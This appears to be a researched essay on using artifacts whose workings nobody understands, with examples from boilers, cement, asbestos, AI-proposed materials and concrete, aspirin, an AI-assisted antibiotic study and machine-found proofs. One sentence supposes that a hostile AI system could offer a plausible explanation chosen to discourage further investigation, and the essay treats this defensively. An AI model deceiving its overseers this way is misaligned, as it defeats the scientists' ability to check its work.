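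The code required extra metal to make up for missing knowledge. With a design margin of four, a vessel's main stress may reach only a quarter of what would break the material. ASME (1969) explained that the code's simpler rules didn't ask designers to calculate the higher stresses around corners and joints, and relied on the margin and rules of thumb to cover them. It admitted that the larger margin "really reflected lack of knowledge." Once engineers could calculate those stresses, ASME allowed smaller margins for vessels with a full analysis. It has since cut the ordinary margin from 4 to 3.5, which permits a wall about an eighth thinner. The Indiana Boiler and Pressure Vessel Rules Board won't let owners apply the smaller margin to vessels built under the larger one.

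An explanation therefore let engineers build a boiler with less steel. Understanding is most valuable where other safeguards are unavailable. ASME also wanted the full analysis for some nuclear vessels that are difficult or impossible to inspect.

### Can people improve what they don't understand?

River mechanics improved boilers even though they misunderstood why they exploded. In 2019 Maxime Derex and three colleagues published an experiment on how this can happen. They gave French students a wheel with a movable weight on each of its four spokes and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. Each student had five attempts, and the next student in a chain of five saw the last two arrangements and their speeds.

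Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres an hour, and the best possible speed was about 154. Afterwards, each student predicted the winner in ten pairs of wheels. The first students in the chains got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but this didn't help. Most of the theories were wrong or incomplete, and students who inherited half of the correct theory mostly tried wheels that fitted that half, much as the acid theory discouraged doctors from looking for anything else in lemons.

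A rival French group disputes the result. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* points out that every quiz question offered "no difference" as a third answer, which was always wrong. Students who expected the three answers to be equally common may have picked it about a third of the time, which would hide what they knew. The group rebuilt the wheel, removed that option, wrote longer tests and added a comparison group that had never used the wheel. This time, understanding rose along with speed. Olivier Morin, an outside researcher, also told Scientific American (*Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*) that the original students hadn't tinkered at random, so they must have understood something.

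Both experiments only checked whether understanding rises alongside performance. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex tested whether understanding is necessary. They gave some of their 900 participants sliders whose payoffs were random, so there was no pattern to learn. The chains still improved, because people kept good settings and passed them on. Participants did better when there was a real pattern, mostly through early gains, but seeing an actual wheel instead of abstract sliders gave no further benefit.

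This is good evidence that people can improve a thing without understanding it, provided they get quick and accurate feedback. The wheel experiments gave feedback after every attempt, and an exploding boiler is also a clear signal. Pellagra took months to develop and appeared only in people with poor diets, so cooks got no such feedback. A computer search likewise gets no feedback on any harm that its score leaves out, such as the strain on the tokamak.

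Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, calls the knowledge that explains why a technique works its "epistemic base". He argues that a technique with a narrow base can work very well but is hard to extend to new problems or repair when conditions change, because people can't tell which variations are worth trying. Mokyr uses this to explain why progress tended to stall for long periods after inventions made before about 1800. Vaccination fits the theory. Edward Jenner introduced it in 1796, but doctors had no second human vaccine until the 1880s, after Louis Pasteur and others had worked out that microbes cause disease.

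Steamboat boilers fit Mokyr's claim less well, since they became much safer while the knowledge behind them was still narrow. His claim seems strongest where trying a variation is slow or dangerous, so it might apply to some AI-designed artifacts more than others. If engineers need an unexplained radio chip to work at a new frequency, they can rerun the search in a simulator, and they lose little by not knowing why the old layout worked. If bacteria become resistant to an unexplained antibiotic, chemists can also search again, but they'll have to test any new drug in patients.

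### Which safeguards depend on slowness?

New practices used to spread slowly, which limited the damage they could do. During Boston's smallpox epidemic of 1721, only 282 of the town's roughly 11,000 people were inoculated. If inoculation had proved disastrous, most of the town would have escaped the harm, and people would have known the cause. A town can trace a new illness to its cause more easily if it adopts one new practice in a generation than if it adopts fifty in a year. This safeguard will be the first to fail when many new designs arrive at once, unless regulators stagger their release.

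Comparing outcomes also becomes harder, mainly because there aren't enough patients. Boylston and Jurin had about 900 inoculated people between them, enough to show a large effect on deaths. If AI systems proposed 1,000 drugs for one disease, testing each on 900 patients against 900 others would take 1.8 million people. Somebody would have to choose which drugs to test, and evidence of mechanism could again help remove poor candidates first. This problem mostly doesn't affect chips, which can be tested without patients.

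Copying a whole procedure takes no more time for a thousand artifacts than for one, but a new design has no long-tested procedure to copy. The remaining safeguard is the rule Alex John London proposed for diagnostic software, which is to use a thing only in the ways people have tested it. That rule is hard to follow if an AI system suggests a slightly better version every month. Each version needs its own tests because a seemingly small change can remove the benefit, as happened when the Royal Navy replaced lemons with limes to prevent scurvy.

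Safety margins don't depend on slowness, because engineers set them on paper, but the engineer has to know which quantity is dangerous. In a boiler it is pressure, and more metal helps. A single tablet of thalidomide in early pregnancy was too much, and no sensible reduction in the dose would have made it safe. ASME's margins also came from long experience with ordinary vessel shapes. A search for the lightest design the rules allow may find an odd shape whose worst stresses lie somewhere the old rules of thumb didn't cover, so the margin would be smaller than it appears.

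Inspection can keep up with new designs if someone pays for enough inspectors. The pressure test of 1852 is a good model because it works on any boiler, whoever designed it and however unusual it looks. Insurance is slower to adapt because companies price policies from past losses, and a new product has no loss record.

### Practices that disappeared

Inoculation and maize cooking don't show that unexplained things can usually be trusted, because practices that work are more likely to survive. Suppose people try 1,000 unexplained remedies, of which 100 are good, and that each century they abandon 90% of the remaining bad ones and lose 10% of the remaining good ones by accident. After two centuries, 81 good remedies and nine bad ones are left, so 90% of the traditional remedies work. A newly invented remedy would still have only a one in ten chance of being good, and the 900 bad ones would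 have harmed many people in the meantime.

Learning from long use works only if people notice what harms them. Doctors bled patients for some two thousand years, although it did no good for most illnesses and often weakened them, because many patients recovered anyway and the doctors took the credit. We know that some maize diets caused pellagra and that some lime juice failed to prevent scurvy because both diseases have distinctive symptoms and chemists eventually found the missing vitamins. A traditional remedy whose harm was as hard to notice as rofecoxib's could still be in use.

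## Can short tests vouch for materials that must last for decades?

A steamboat owner found out fairly quickly whether a boiler was any good, but the maker of a new cement, cable or insulation has to decide now whether to sell it and may not find out for thirty years. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of communications satellites, whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years.

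The usual solution is *accelerated ageing*, which means making a thing fail sooner and using the result to estimate how long it would last in normal use. Sometimes testers can do this just by using it more often. One washing-machine bearing typically lasts 12 years at eight loads a week, so at 112 loads a week it should last about ten months, provided the rest between loads doesn't affect wear. A wall is already in constant use, so testers usually heat the material instead.

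### The arithmetic of a hot test

Heat speeds up chemical decay because molecules need a certain minimum energy to react, and more of them have it when they are hot. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius described the effect in the late nineteenth century. His formula gives the *acceleration factor*, the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing stands for:

acceleration factor = exp[(E/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

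exp[x] means e (about 2.718) to the power x. E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must get over to react, in electronvolts (eV). The constant k, about 0.0000862 eV per kelvin, converts temperature into energy. T_use and T_test are the temperatures during normal use and during the test, in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273.15).

Suppose a plastic survives 1,000 hours, about six weeks, at 85 °C. The equivalent time at 25 °C is longer by a factor of e^(6.52E), where E is the activation energy in eV and 6.52 is the approximate value of (1/k)(1/298.15 − 1/358.15). If E is 0.7 eV, the factor is 96 and the test is equivalent to about 11 years. If E is 0.4 eV, the factor is 13.6 and the same test is equivalent to about a year and a half.

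Testers can estimate the energy barrier E by running the test at several temperatures. A plastic that fails after 1,000 hours at 85 °C should last about 2,700 hours at 70 °C if E is 0.7 eV, but only about 1,800 if E is 0.4 eV. Testing at several temperatures takes time, so companies often assume a value from experience. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* describes testing chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C and treating that as ten years at 55 °C, assuming E is 0.7 eV. The company's own speed-up factor of 77 gives just under nine years. If E for some fault were 0.4 eV, the test would cover only about 16 months at 55 °C.

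Alex John London's main point about medicine is that a drug trial can be interpreted without knowing how the drug works. Interpreting a high-temperature test, however, requires some idea of how the material fails, though not a full theory, because the activation energy (E) used to extrapolate from the test is specific to a particular reaction. Escobar and Meeker also accept long experience with similar materials as a justification for extrapolating, but a material from a new family has neither that experience nor a known way of failing.

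### Failures that the oven doesn't show

A material can also fail through a second reaction that heat speeds up much less. Suppose one reaction has an energy barrier of 1.0 eV and ruins a plastic after 1,000 hours at 85 °C. A second has a barrier of 0.3 eV and would take 5,000 hours at that temperature, so the test ends before it shows. At 25 °C the first reaction would take 77 years and the second would take four. A tester who saw only the first reaction would predict that the plastic lasts 77 years, even after measuring that reaction's barrier correctly.

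Adding a second test at 70 °C wouldn't help, because the first reaction still causes the failure at that temperature. The second reaction causes it only below about 61 °C, where the samples take more than a year to fail.

American makers of plastic gas pipe rated it by keeping samples under pressure for 10,000 hours, a little over a year, and extending the trend to 100,000 hours. The samples mostly failed by stretching and bursting, but some pipes in the ground slowly cracked, which the trend line didn't account for. In 1998 the US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the procedure might have overrated much of the pipe made from the 1960s to the early 1980s. By then the industry had added hotter tests that cause the slow cracking sooner, so an accelerated test could find this failure once people knew to look for it.

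Too much heat can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of light-emitting diodes in which a new kind of failure appeared at 130 °C and the highest current. When engineers included those results, the formula gave physically impossible lifetimes at room temperature. Plastics are especially hard to test with heat because they soften or melt, and a soft plastic can decay by reactions that hardly happen in a rigid one.

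Operators of nuclear power stations face this question with the plastics in their cables and seals. In Sweden, they aim to run their plants for up to 80 years. Jacobson and Celina (2026), in *Use, limitations and possibilities of Arrhenius based extrapolations for LTO studies*, asked specialists in Europe and the Americas how to test such parts and found no agreed method. Under the Swedish plants' own rules, the acceleration factor (how many times faster a part ages in the test than in use) can be at most 250, and testers must assume an activation energy of 0.8 eV if they don't know the actual value.

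A test that speeds up ageing by a factor of 250 covers forty years in 58 days. If the real energy barrier is 0.6 eV, the factor drops to about 63 and the same test covers only ten years. The reliability engineer R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, thought factors of about 10 reasonable and much larger ones "figments of the imagination." At a factor of 10, eighty years of ageing would take eight years in the oven. A power station's operator could probably manage that by starting early, but few companies with a new product would wait that long.

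### High-alumina cement

Ordinary concrete takes weeks to reach its working strength, but concrete made with high-alumina cement is strong within a day. British factories used it in the 1950s and 1960s for ready-made roof and floor beams, because they could empty and refill the moulds sooner. But over the years, the crystals that form first in this cement change into more stable ones that take up less room, which leaves the concrete full of pores and much weaker. Warmth and damp speed up the change.

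In June 1973 the roof of a school hall in Camden, north London, collapsed. In February 1974 roof beams fell at a school swimming pool in Stepney, east London. Nobody died. Other faults contributed, including beams that rested on too narrow a ledge in Camden and chemical attack from the plaster in Stepney. The government then advised owners to check their buildings, and the British codes stopped allowing the cement in structural concrete. Of the tens of thousands of buildings that contained it, most proved safe, largely because their beams were stronger than they needed to be.

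Researchers had reported by the 1930s that high-alumina cement loses strength over time, and in 1963 the engineer Adam Neville published a long paper warning against using it in structures. West Germany had already restricted it after collapses there. British rules still allowed it if makers kept the water content low, because the people who wrote them believed enough strength would remain. Testers could also bring on the change quickly, with a few days in warm water. The rule-writers knew how the cement failed but misjudged how much it would matter in real buildings, where makers didn't always control the water.

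A later British case, involving a lightweight, bubbly concrete called RAAC, was more expensive. Builders used RAAC for roof planks from the 1950s to the 1990s. The steel bars inside rely on a coating to prevent rust, and water that gets in can weaken a plank with little visible warning. Government researchers reported sagging and cracked planks in the 1990s, but here too most owners acted much later. A school roof in Kent collapsed over a weekend in 2018. In August 2023, days before term began, the government told more than 100 schools to close the affected buildings. The health service alone set aside £698 million for RAAC between 2021 and 2025.

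### Asbestos

Accelerated ageing tests measure how a material decays, but asbestos was dangerous partly because it hardly decays. It doesn't burn or rot, so it was excellent insulation and would have passed any ageing test that used heat. Because it is so durable, long fibres stay in the lungs for decades after someone breathes them in.

Britain had early evidence that asbestos was harmful. In 1930 a government study of 363 asbestos textile workers reported that 95 had scarred lungs, and Britain introduced dust rules for factories in 1931. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll studied 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of one factory. Eleven had died of lung cancer, compared with about one expected from national death rates. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 33 cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer of the lining of the lungs, mostly in people who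 had lived or worked near asbestos mines. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

Asbestos diseases still kill about 5,000 people a year in Britain, because mesothelioma usually appears 30 years or more after exposure. In the United States, companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on asbestos claims by 2002.

Most of this damage happened because people ignored evidence. They could have acted on Doll's figures without knowing how the fibres cause cancer. But the cancers take decades to appear, so evidence of them could only come from people exposed decades earlier, and nobody was exposed to a new material that long ago.

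Understanding how asbestos causes disease has since made a short test possible. Researchers found that the most dangerous fibres are long, thin and slow to dissolve, so immune cells can't remove them. Since 1997, European rules have let makers of mineral wool avoid a cancer label if, among other options, its long fibres disappear from rats' lungs with a half-life of less than ten days. A test lasting weeks can therefore provide useful evidence about a disease that takes decades to develop, but only about harm that works the way asbestos does. Someone checking an AI-designed insulation could run this test today.

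### What AI has proposed so far

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which almost 400,000 were stable. In this field "stable" means that the atoms have no lower-energy arrangement, whether as one crystal or a mixture of several. This is a poor guide to how long an object will last. Diamond isn't stable by this standard at ordinary pressure, because graphite has lower energy, yet diamonds last. Pure iron is stable by this standard, which compares it only with other arrangements of iron atoms, but it rusts in air and water.

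Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, checked part of GNoME's list and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, believable and useful. By their counts, 41,667 of the 384,870 stable entries, about 11%, contain strongly radioactive elements such as actinium or plutonium. Many others depend on an unlikely ordering of atoms. One proposed compound puts terbium and samarium atoms in separate positions, although the two are so alike that they would almost certainly mix. The underlying calculations are for absolute zero, where the tendency to mix has no effect.

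Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a known structure, but ten is a small sample. If a quarter of the entries had no known relative, all ten would still match about one time in 18. A variation on a known compound can also be valuable. Traces of impurity, for example, make silicon useful in chips. They say that most breakthroughs in materials came from exploring compounds that people already had.

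A-Lab is a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, where software chooses recipes and robots mix and heat the powders. In 2023 its team reported making 41 new crystalline compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. The system identified each product by shining X-rays through the powder and comparing the pattern with the one expected.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the products in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. They thought about two thirds were probably known compounds in which the atoms were mixed instead of neatly ordered. The A-Lab team, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, responded in *Author Correction*, which Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (2026) dates to January 2026. The team said that "new" had meant new to their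 prediction software, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data, checked the other 40 by hand and stood by 36.

That largely settles, in the critics' favour, whether the materials were new, but it may not settle whether they were identified correctly. The team went back to the same kind of X-ray pattern, which Leeman and colleagues point out sometimes can't distinguish an ordered crystal from a mixed one.

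The gap between proposing a material and making it is still wide. The review *From prediction to realization* compares millions of predicted structures with several hundred that anyone had made. Investors seem undeterred. Dina (2026) reports in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push* that the British company CuspAI raised $450 million in July 2026 and has more than 45 partners in a project to develop new materials. Microsoft announced in 2025 that its AI tools had helped find a computer coolant, which a laboratory then made as a prototype.

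For now, the lack of durability data on these crystals does little harm, because hardly anyone is using them. Concrete is different.

### Concrete mixes chosen by software

Meta worked with the cement company Amrize and the University of Illinois to use an AI-designed concrete in part of a floor slab at a data centre in Rosemount, Minnesota. According to Building Design+Construction's *Meta data center to use an AI-optimized concrete mix for enhanced strength*, the mix reached a strength of 4,000 pounds per square inch 43% faster than the original and shrank 9.5% less. Meta's *AI for American produced cement and concrete* (2026) reports a nearly 10% lower risk of cracking. If that figure is the shrinkage measurement, it overstates the result, because shrinkage is only one cause of cracks.

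For *BOxCrete*, Baten, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) cast 123 mixes of mortar and concrete with different amounts of cement, water, fly ash (a waste from coal power stations) and slag (a waste from ironmaking). They crushed samples after 1, 3, 5, 14 and 28 days, which gave 533 measurements. A statistical model learned to predict strength from the recipe and the age, and to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. The software then proposed recipes that should be strong and cause little carbon dioxide, and the team tested them and fed the results back into the model. Its predictions are typically off by about 690 pounds per square inch, which is a large error for a mix with a strength of 4,000, so a builder would need to test a mix before pouring a floor with it.

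Chemists know roughly what each ingredient in these mixes does, including that fly ash and slag react more slowly than cement and add strength later. The concern is the score, which covers strength up to 28 days and carbon emissions but not how the material performs after 30 years. A similar search in 1955, with any cement allowed and extra credit for strength after one day, would probably have ranked high-alumina cement near the top.

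The Illinois search ran little risk of that mistake because it chose among ingredients that builders have used for decades. The risk will grow as suppliers look for substitutes for fly ash and slag, which Baten and colleagues say are becoming scarce. They note that calcined clays and ash dug out of old dumps are attracting interest. A recipe with an unfamiliar ingredient needs more than a 28-day test, whether a person or an AI proposed it. Meta says its software changes nothing about laboratory checks, field trials, engineers' approval or building codes. Those steps protect against a weak mix, but how well they protect against slow decay depends on the experience they are based on.

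### Long tests and wide margins

People have built lasting things with very little theory. The concrete dome of the Pantheon in Rome has stood for about 1,900 years, although its survival doesn't show how many other Roman roofs fell down. Baten and colleagues describe even ordinary modern mix design as "largely empirical", with a great deal of trial and error. A 28-day test works for familiar mixes mainly because engineers have watched similar concrete for more than a century and know that it usually keeps getting stronger.

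Years of testing can show how a material weakens over time without a theory of what happens inside it, as they did for wood. A wooden beam that carries a load for ten minutes may break under the same load after some years. In the 1940s the US Forest Products Laboratory in Madison, Wisconsin, loaded small wooden beams and kept some of them loaded for years. It published a curve drawn through the results in 1951, and American designers still assume that wood can carry for ten years only about five-eighths of what it can carry for ten minutes. This method requires the material to stay the same throughout the tests, so a company that improves its composite every few months would never finish its curve.

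Most buildings with high-alumina cement beams survived because they had spare strength, and extra metal protected boilers in the same way. Making asbestos thicker would not have helped, because the danger came from breathing it.

Owners of nuclear reactors test the vessel's steel slowly while the reactor is in use. They put capsules of the same steel inside the vessel, usually a little closer to the core than the wall is, so that radiation damages the samples faster. The samples age only somewhat faster than the wall and in nearly the same conditions. Every few years the owners take out a capsule and break the samples to see how brittle the steel has become, and they get the results before the wall reaches the same state.

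The maker of an unexplained cement could do much the same by casting slabs several years before the first building, leaving them outdoors, and breaking some every so often to test them. The slabs would be older than any of the buildings, so a fault would show up in them before it appeared in a building in a similar climate. But somebody would have to keep testing slabs for fifty years, possibly long after the company had stopped selling the cement.

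## Can the explanation come later, and can AI supply it?

A company that breaks test slabs for fifty years also has fifty years to find out how its cement ages. Intellectual debt is much less worrying if people usually find the explanation soon, but Zittrain doubts that they do. In Slashdot's *Will Machine Learning Build Up Dangerous 'Intellectual Debt'?*, a summary of his 2019 essay, he writes that we expect to explain such answers eventually, but "too often we never get around to it." People did explain one of his examples, aspirin, though slowly.

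### How long aspirin took

The Bayer chemist Felix Hoffmann made the first pure sample of aspirin in August 1897, according to *Novel Applications of NSAIDs*, and the company started selling it in 1899. Nobody knew how it worked until 72 years later, when Vane (1971) showed in *Inhibition of prostaglandin synthesis as a mechanism of action for aspirin-like drugs* that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances that help to cause pain and inflammation.

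Zittrain dates the explanation to 1995, a delay of 96 years, but researchers had worked out much of the detail before then. *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin* recounts how, in the mid-1970s, Majerus and colleagues used radioactively labelled aspirin to show that the drug leaves a small piece of itself attached to the enzyme that makes prostaglandins. In *The structural basis of aspirin activity inferred from the crystal structure*, Loll, Picot and Garavito (1995) used X-rays to see where the piece goes. They treated the enzyme with a close chemical relative of aspirin and found that the piece plugs the channel leading to the enzyme's active site, without changing the enzyme's overall shape much.

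People still disagree about whether aspirin's mechanism has been fully explained. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (1982) announcing Vane's prize already treats it as clarified. Simon, Bozenhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism of action, potency and efficacy*, call it "still unclear", because aspirin affects at least five biochemical pathways and nobody is certain which matter.

The dates differ because each marks the answer to a different question. Researchers knew by 1971 which substances aspirin reduces, by the mid-1970s what it does to the enzyme, and by 1995 what the blocked enzyme looks like. Simon and colleagues want to know which of the drug's effects on cells bring the relief, and that is harder to establish.

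Even so, "still unclear" seems too strong. Prostaglandins protect the stomach lining, so Vane's discovery also explained why aspirin can cause ulcers. The Nobel Assembly says that period pain seems to come from an excess of prostaglandins in the womb, and that drugs which block them relieve it. A wrong explanation would probably not have fitted so many facts it wasn't developed to explain. The finer detail was also useful because it led researchers to test aspirin together with ibuprofen.

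The explanation also led to new drugs. UChicago Medicine's *Aspirin target deciphered* (1994) quotes Michael Garavito, one of the researchers, who said that three years earlier drug companies had agreed "you couldn't build a better aspirin." Several groups then discovered that the enzyme has a second form, COX-2, which became the target for rofecoxib. Chemists could use the explanation to design the drug, but not to determine whether it was safe.

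Nobody seems to have measured how long such explanations usually take. Researchers identified thalidomide's target 53 years after the drug's launch. They published abaucin's mechanism in the same paper as its discovery, but lithium's is still uncertain. Most approved drugs now have a listed target, so people usually find at least the first step of an explanation eventually.

### Enterololin

In October 2025 Jonathan Stokes's group at McMaster University, which had discovered abaucin, announced another antibiotic, enterololin. Catacutan, Tran and colleagues, in *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, tested 10,747 molecules on a strain of *E. coli* linked to Crohn's disease and found that enterololin kills *E. coli* and its close relatives but spares most other gut bacteria. They found the drug through an ordinary laboratory screen,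 without AI design, and then used AI to help find out how it works.

The researchers used DiffDock, an AI model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. It starts with rough guesses about the molecule's position and refines them until it reaches the most likely fit. According to *Researchers discover new antibiotic for IBD* (Dillon, 2025), DiffDock took 100 seconds to predict that enterololin attacks LolCDE, *E. coli*'s version of the transport machinery that abaucin disrupts.

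Stokes stresses that this was only a prediction, and the group still did its usual laboratory work. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* describes three experiments, two of them the same tests that had explained abaucin. Bacteria that had become resistant to the drug had mutations mostly in two of the genes for LolCDE, and the genes that the drug switched on or off also pointed to the transport system. In the third experiment, the researchers used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to make bacteria produce less of the suspected target, and the result agreed with the prediction.

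The resistant bacteria are probably the best evidence. The two genes make up roughly 2,400 of the 4.6 million letters in *E. coli*'s DNA, so a random mutation would land in one of them about once in 1,900 times. Two independent mutants would both have changes there by chance about once in 3.7 million times. Several such mutants are very hard to explain unless the drug acts on that machinery or something closely tied to it.

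Stokes says a thorough study of a drug's mechanism can take up to two years and cost about $2 million, and that this one took six months and cost $60,000. Savings like that would make it much easier to supply missing explanations later, but the comparison depends on Stokes's own estimate of the usual cost. The group had also recently worked on the same transport system, which presumably saved some time.

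It isn't clear how much the AI contributed. Gartrell and colleagues, who work on a rival drug, write that after abaucin the group was looking for more molecules that act on this system, and used the docking prediction to test whether this one did. If so, DiffDock confirmed a suspicion instead of picking one protein out of thousands. Catacutan and colleagues also say that the molecule's structure guided their search. A single success can't show how often such predictions are right, since a wrong one would probably not have made the news. Regina Barzilay, whose laboratory developed DiffDock, said in MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance. Here's how* that this use of AI is still uncommon.

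Enterololin isn't fully explained either. It is much weaker against *Serratia marcescens*, a bacterium with the same kind of transport system, and Gartrell and colleagues say it is hard to see why. They also note that chemists already knew that the molecule blocks Bub1, an enzyme human cells use when they divide. Tests on human kidney cells were reassuring, but explaining how a drug kills bacteria doesn't explain its effects on the patient.

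DiffDock can only suggest proteins. It would probably have missed how halicin works, because halicin seems to collapse a difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane. DiffDock also helps only with the first step, finding what the drug acts on. That is most of the explanation for an antibiotic, because killing the bacteria is the benefit. But researchers already know rentosertib's target and want to know whether and why blocking it helps a scarred lung.

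Nobody had to know how DiffDock reached its answer, because the experiments were on bacteria, not on the model. No one has yet fully explained how a large neural network works, but that doesn't make a molecule any harder to explain.

### What confirms a mechanism

Researchers have other ways to find or confirm a drug's target. Gartrell and colleagues describe how chemists did this for fendiline, an old heart drug that also kills some bacteria. They attached a chemical group to the drug that bonds to nearby proteins when exposed to light, then isolated the protein it had bonded to. That protein was part of the same transport system as abaucin's target. They also checked the result by making bacteria produce less of the protein. These methods can fail in different ways, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than getting the same result twice from one method.

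More complicated treatments need more comparisons. Simon and colleagues consider a leukaemia therapy in which doctors take a patient's immune cells, add a receptor that recognises the cancer, and put them back. To show that the receptor and the living immune cells are both necessary, researchers would compare the treatment with unmodified immune cells, cells with an empty receptor, dead cells, and other kinds of cell carrying the receptor. They can make all of these comparisons in a dish and most of them in mice, but only one or two are ethical in patients, because the others would mean giving sick people a treatment that is expected to fail.

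For this reason, most trials that show a treatment works don't show how. Simon and colleagues looked at the trials behind all 27 living-cell therapies approved in the United States by February 2024 and found that the trials for 25 of them revealed little about the mechanism. One exception was Provenge, a prostate cancer treatment, whose makers compared activated immune cells with the same cells unactivated. London argued that a trial doesn't need a theory of how the treatment works. Most of these trials didn't provide one either, so someone has to fund that work separately.

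Researchers can also check whether patients do better when the proposed cause is stronger. For Kymriah, a leukaemia therapy of the kind just described, the company measured how much of a signalling protein each batch of cells released when exposed to their target. Patients whose cells released more were more likely to go into remission, but the amounts overlapped between patients who responded and those who didn't. Only five of the 63 patients clearly failed to respond, so the trial could hardly have settled the question.

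A well-written explanation is not evidence of this kind. Suppose the mechanisms an AI system proposes are right 30% of the time, and its prose is equally convincing whether they are right or wrong. A biologist who has read the prose should still put the chance that a mechanism is right at 30%. Now suppose the resistant-mutant experiment gives the predicted result for 90% of right mechanisms and 1% of wrong ones. If it gives that result, the chance rises to about 97%.

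People believed plausible but wrong explanations long before AI, such as the acid theory of scurvy. But an AI system can write a plausible explanation of any result in seconds, and if it has already seen the data, its explanation will fit them. If the same system designed the artifact and might be hostile, it could choose an explanation that discourages further investigation. The remedy is to ask for an untested prediction that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong.

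Checking an AI's explanation should be easiest for radio chips. If an AI system claims that a certain patch of metal on one of the USC chips suppresses interference at a certain frequency, an engineer can test the claim by deleting the patch in a simulator. A chip has many patches that affect one another, so a complete account would take many such tests, but each would be faster and cheaper than growing resistant bacteria.

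### Proof without insight

For some artifacts, a proof can serve much of the purpose of an explanation. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) using 48 multiplications, compared with 64 for the school method. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen had shown how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. Before AlphaEvolve, nobody had improved on 49 for matrices of complex numbers (which include ordinary numbers) with a method that also works on larger matrices cut into blocks.

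AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices is easy to check. Each of its 48 steps multiplies a weighted sum of numbers from one matrix by a weighted sum of numbers from the other, and each number in the answer is a weighted sum of the 48 results. That sum must contain the right products of one number from each matrix exactly once, and no others. Each matrix has 16 numbers, as does the answer, so a computer has to check 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 sums of 48 terms each, which takes a fraction of a second. If they are all right, the method works for every pair of 4×4 matrices, so users can't stray outside a tested range. But the check doesn't show why 48 multiplications are enough, or whether 47 would be.

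The proof covers exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers off. Rounding errors can build up differently in different methods, so a programmer has to study them separately. The proof also doesn't cover speed. A method with fewer multiplications usually needs more additions and can run slower than the school method on a chip.

Proofs about ordinary software have similar limits. Suppose a programmer or an AI system proves that a program can't crash with a memory error, provided it does one thing at a time and its input is below a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs or whether the program gives the right answers. Even a failed attempt at a proof can be useful, because it may point to a bug.

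A proof shows that an exact claim holds in an exact model. This works well for algorithms and fairly well for software, because people wrote the rules that computers follow. The laws of electromagnetism give a good model of a radio chip, although the manufactured chip never quite matches the design. Nobody has an exact model of the body that could be used to prove claims about a drug. Engineers could prove that the software in an insulin pump never delivers more than the set dose, but they can't prove that the dose is safe for a particular patient.

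Mathematicians have argued before about proofs that nobody can follow in full. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could read. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, argue that mathematicians came to accept the proof partly because people had designed its strategy and understood it. They point out that an AI-written proof may have no strategy that any person understands. A mathematician might then check every line and learn that the result is true without learning why.

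### Do people still need to understand?

Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI will become more accurate and efficient than people at the main tasks of science, but argue that people should still understand the results. They call a finding *verified* if accepted methods have confirmed it, and *understood* only if people can also explain it, defend it and argue against it. They would still let doctors use an AI-found treatment that has passed its trials, but researchers would label it verified but not understood. Researchers would first try to explain the findings whose failure would do the most harm or be hardest to reverse, and those that many others depend on. Zittrain's balance sheet would serve much the same purpose.

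The philosopher Ortmann thinks that relying on AI requires only evidence that it is reliable. Heidari and Mohseni cite Ortmann and reply that when we trust a human expert, somebody still understands the subject and can answer questions. For an unexplained drug, Ortmann's standard seems enough within the tested range, since a good trial establishes reliability there, but it doesn't help a doctor whose patient differs from everyone in the trial.

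Heidari and Mohseni give several reasons for wanting people to understand, not all of which bear on whether to use an artifact. One is that understanding is valuable in itself, which may justify paying scientists but would be a poor reason to withhold an antibiotic. A better one is that people have to notice and correct failures, and they can't do that safely if their only check comes from the systems they are checking. Heidari and Mohseni concede that explaining results that already work takes money and effort that could go into finding new ones.

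Jeannot, who fears that people will come to depend on AI for explanations, gives an economic reason why universities might train fewer scientists. Research hardware becomes obsolete within three to five years, so its owners want to use it heavily. A researcher trained in their twenties, by contrast, may still be working and teaching thirty years later. If an AI system does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, buying more computing power may look like a better choice than training the student.

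Some evidence suggests that relying on AI weakens the skills people need to check it. Heidari and Mohseni cite an experiment in which people who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well afterwards, were worse at finding errors, and saved no significant time. This is only one experiment, but people will need to find errors when an unexplained artifact fails. Heidari and Mohseni suggest testing understanding by having people explain and defend their work without AI, as in oral exams. A company could test whether its chemists understand an AI-written explanation of a drug by asking them to predict the result of the next experiment on their own.

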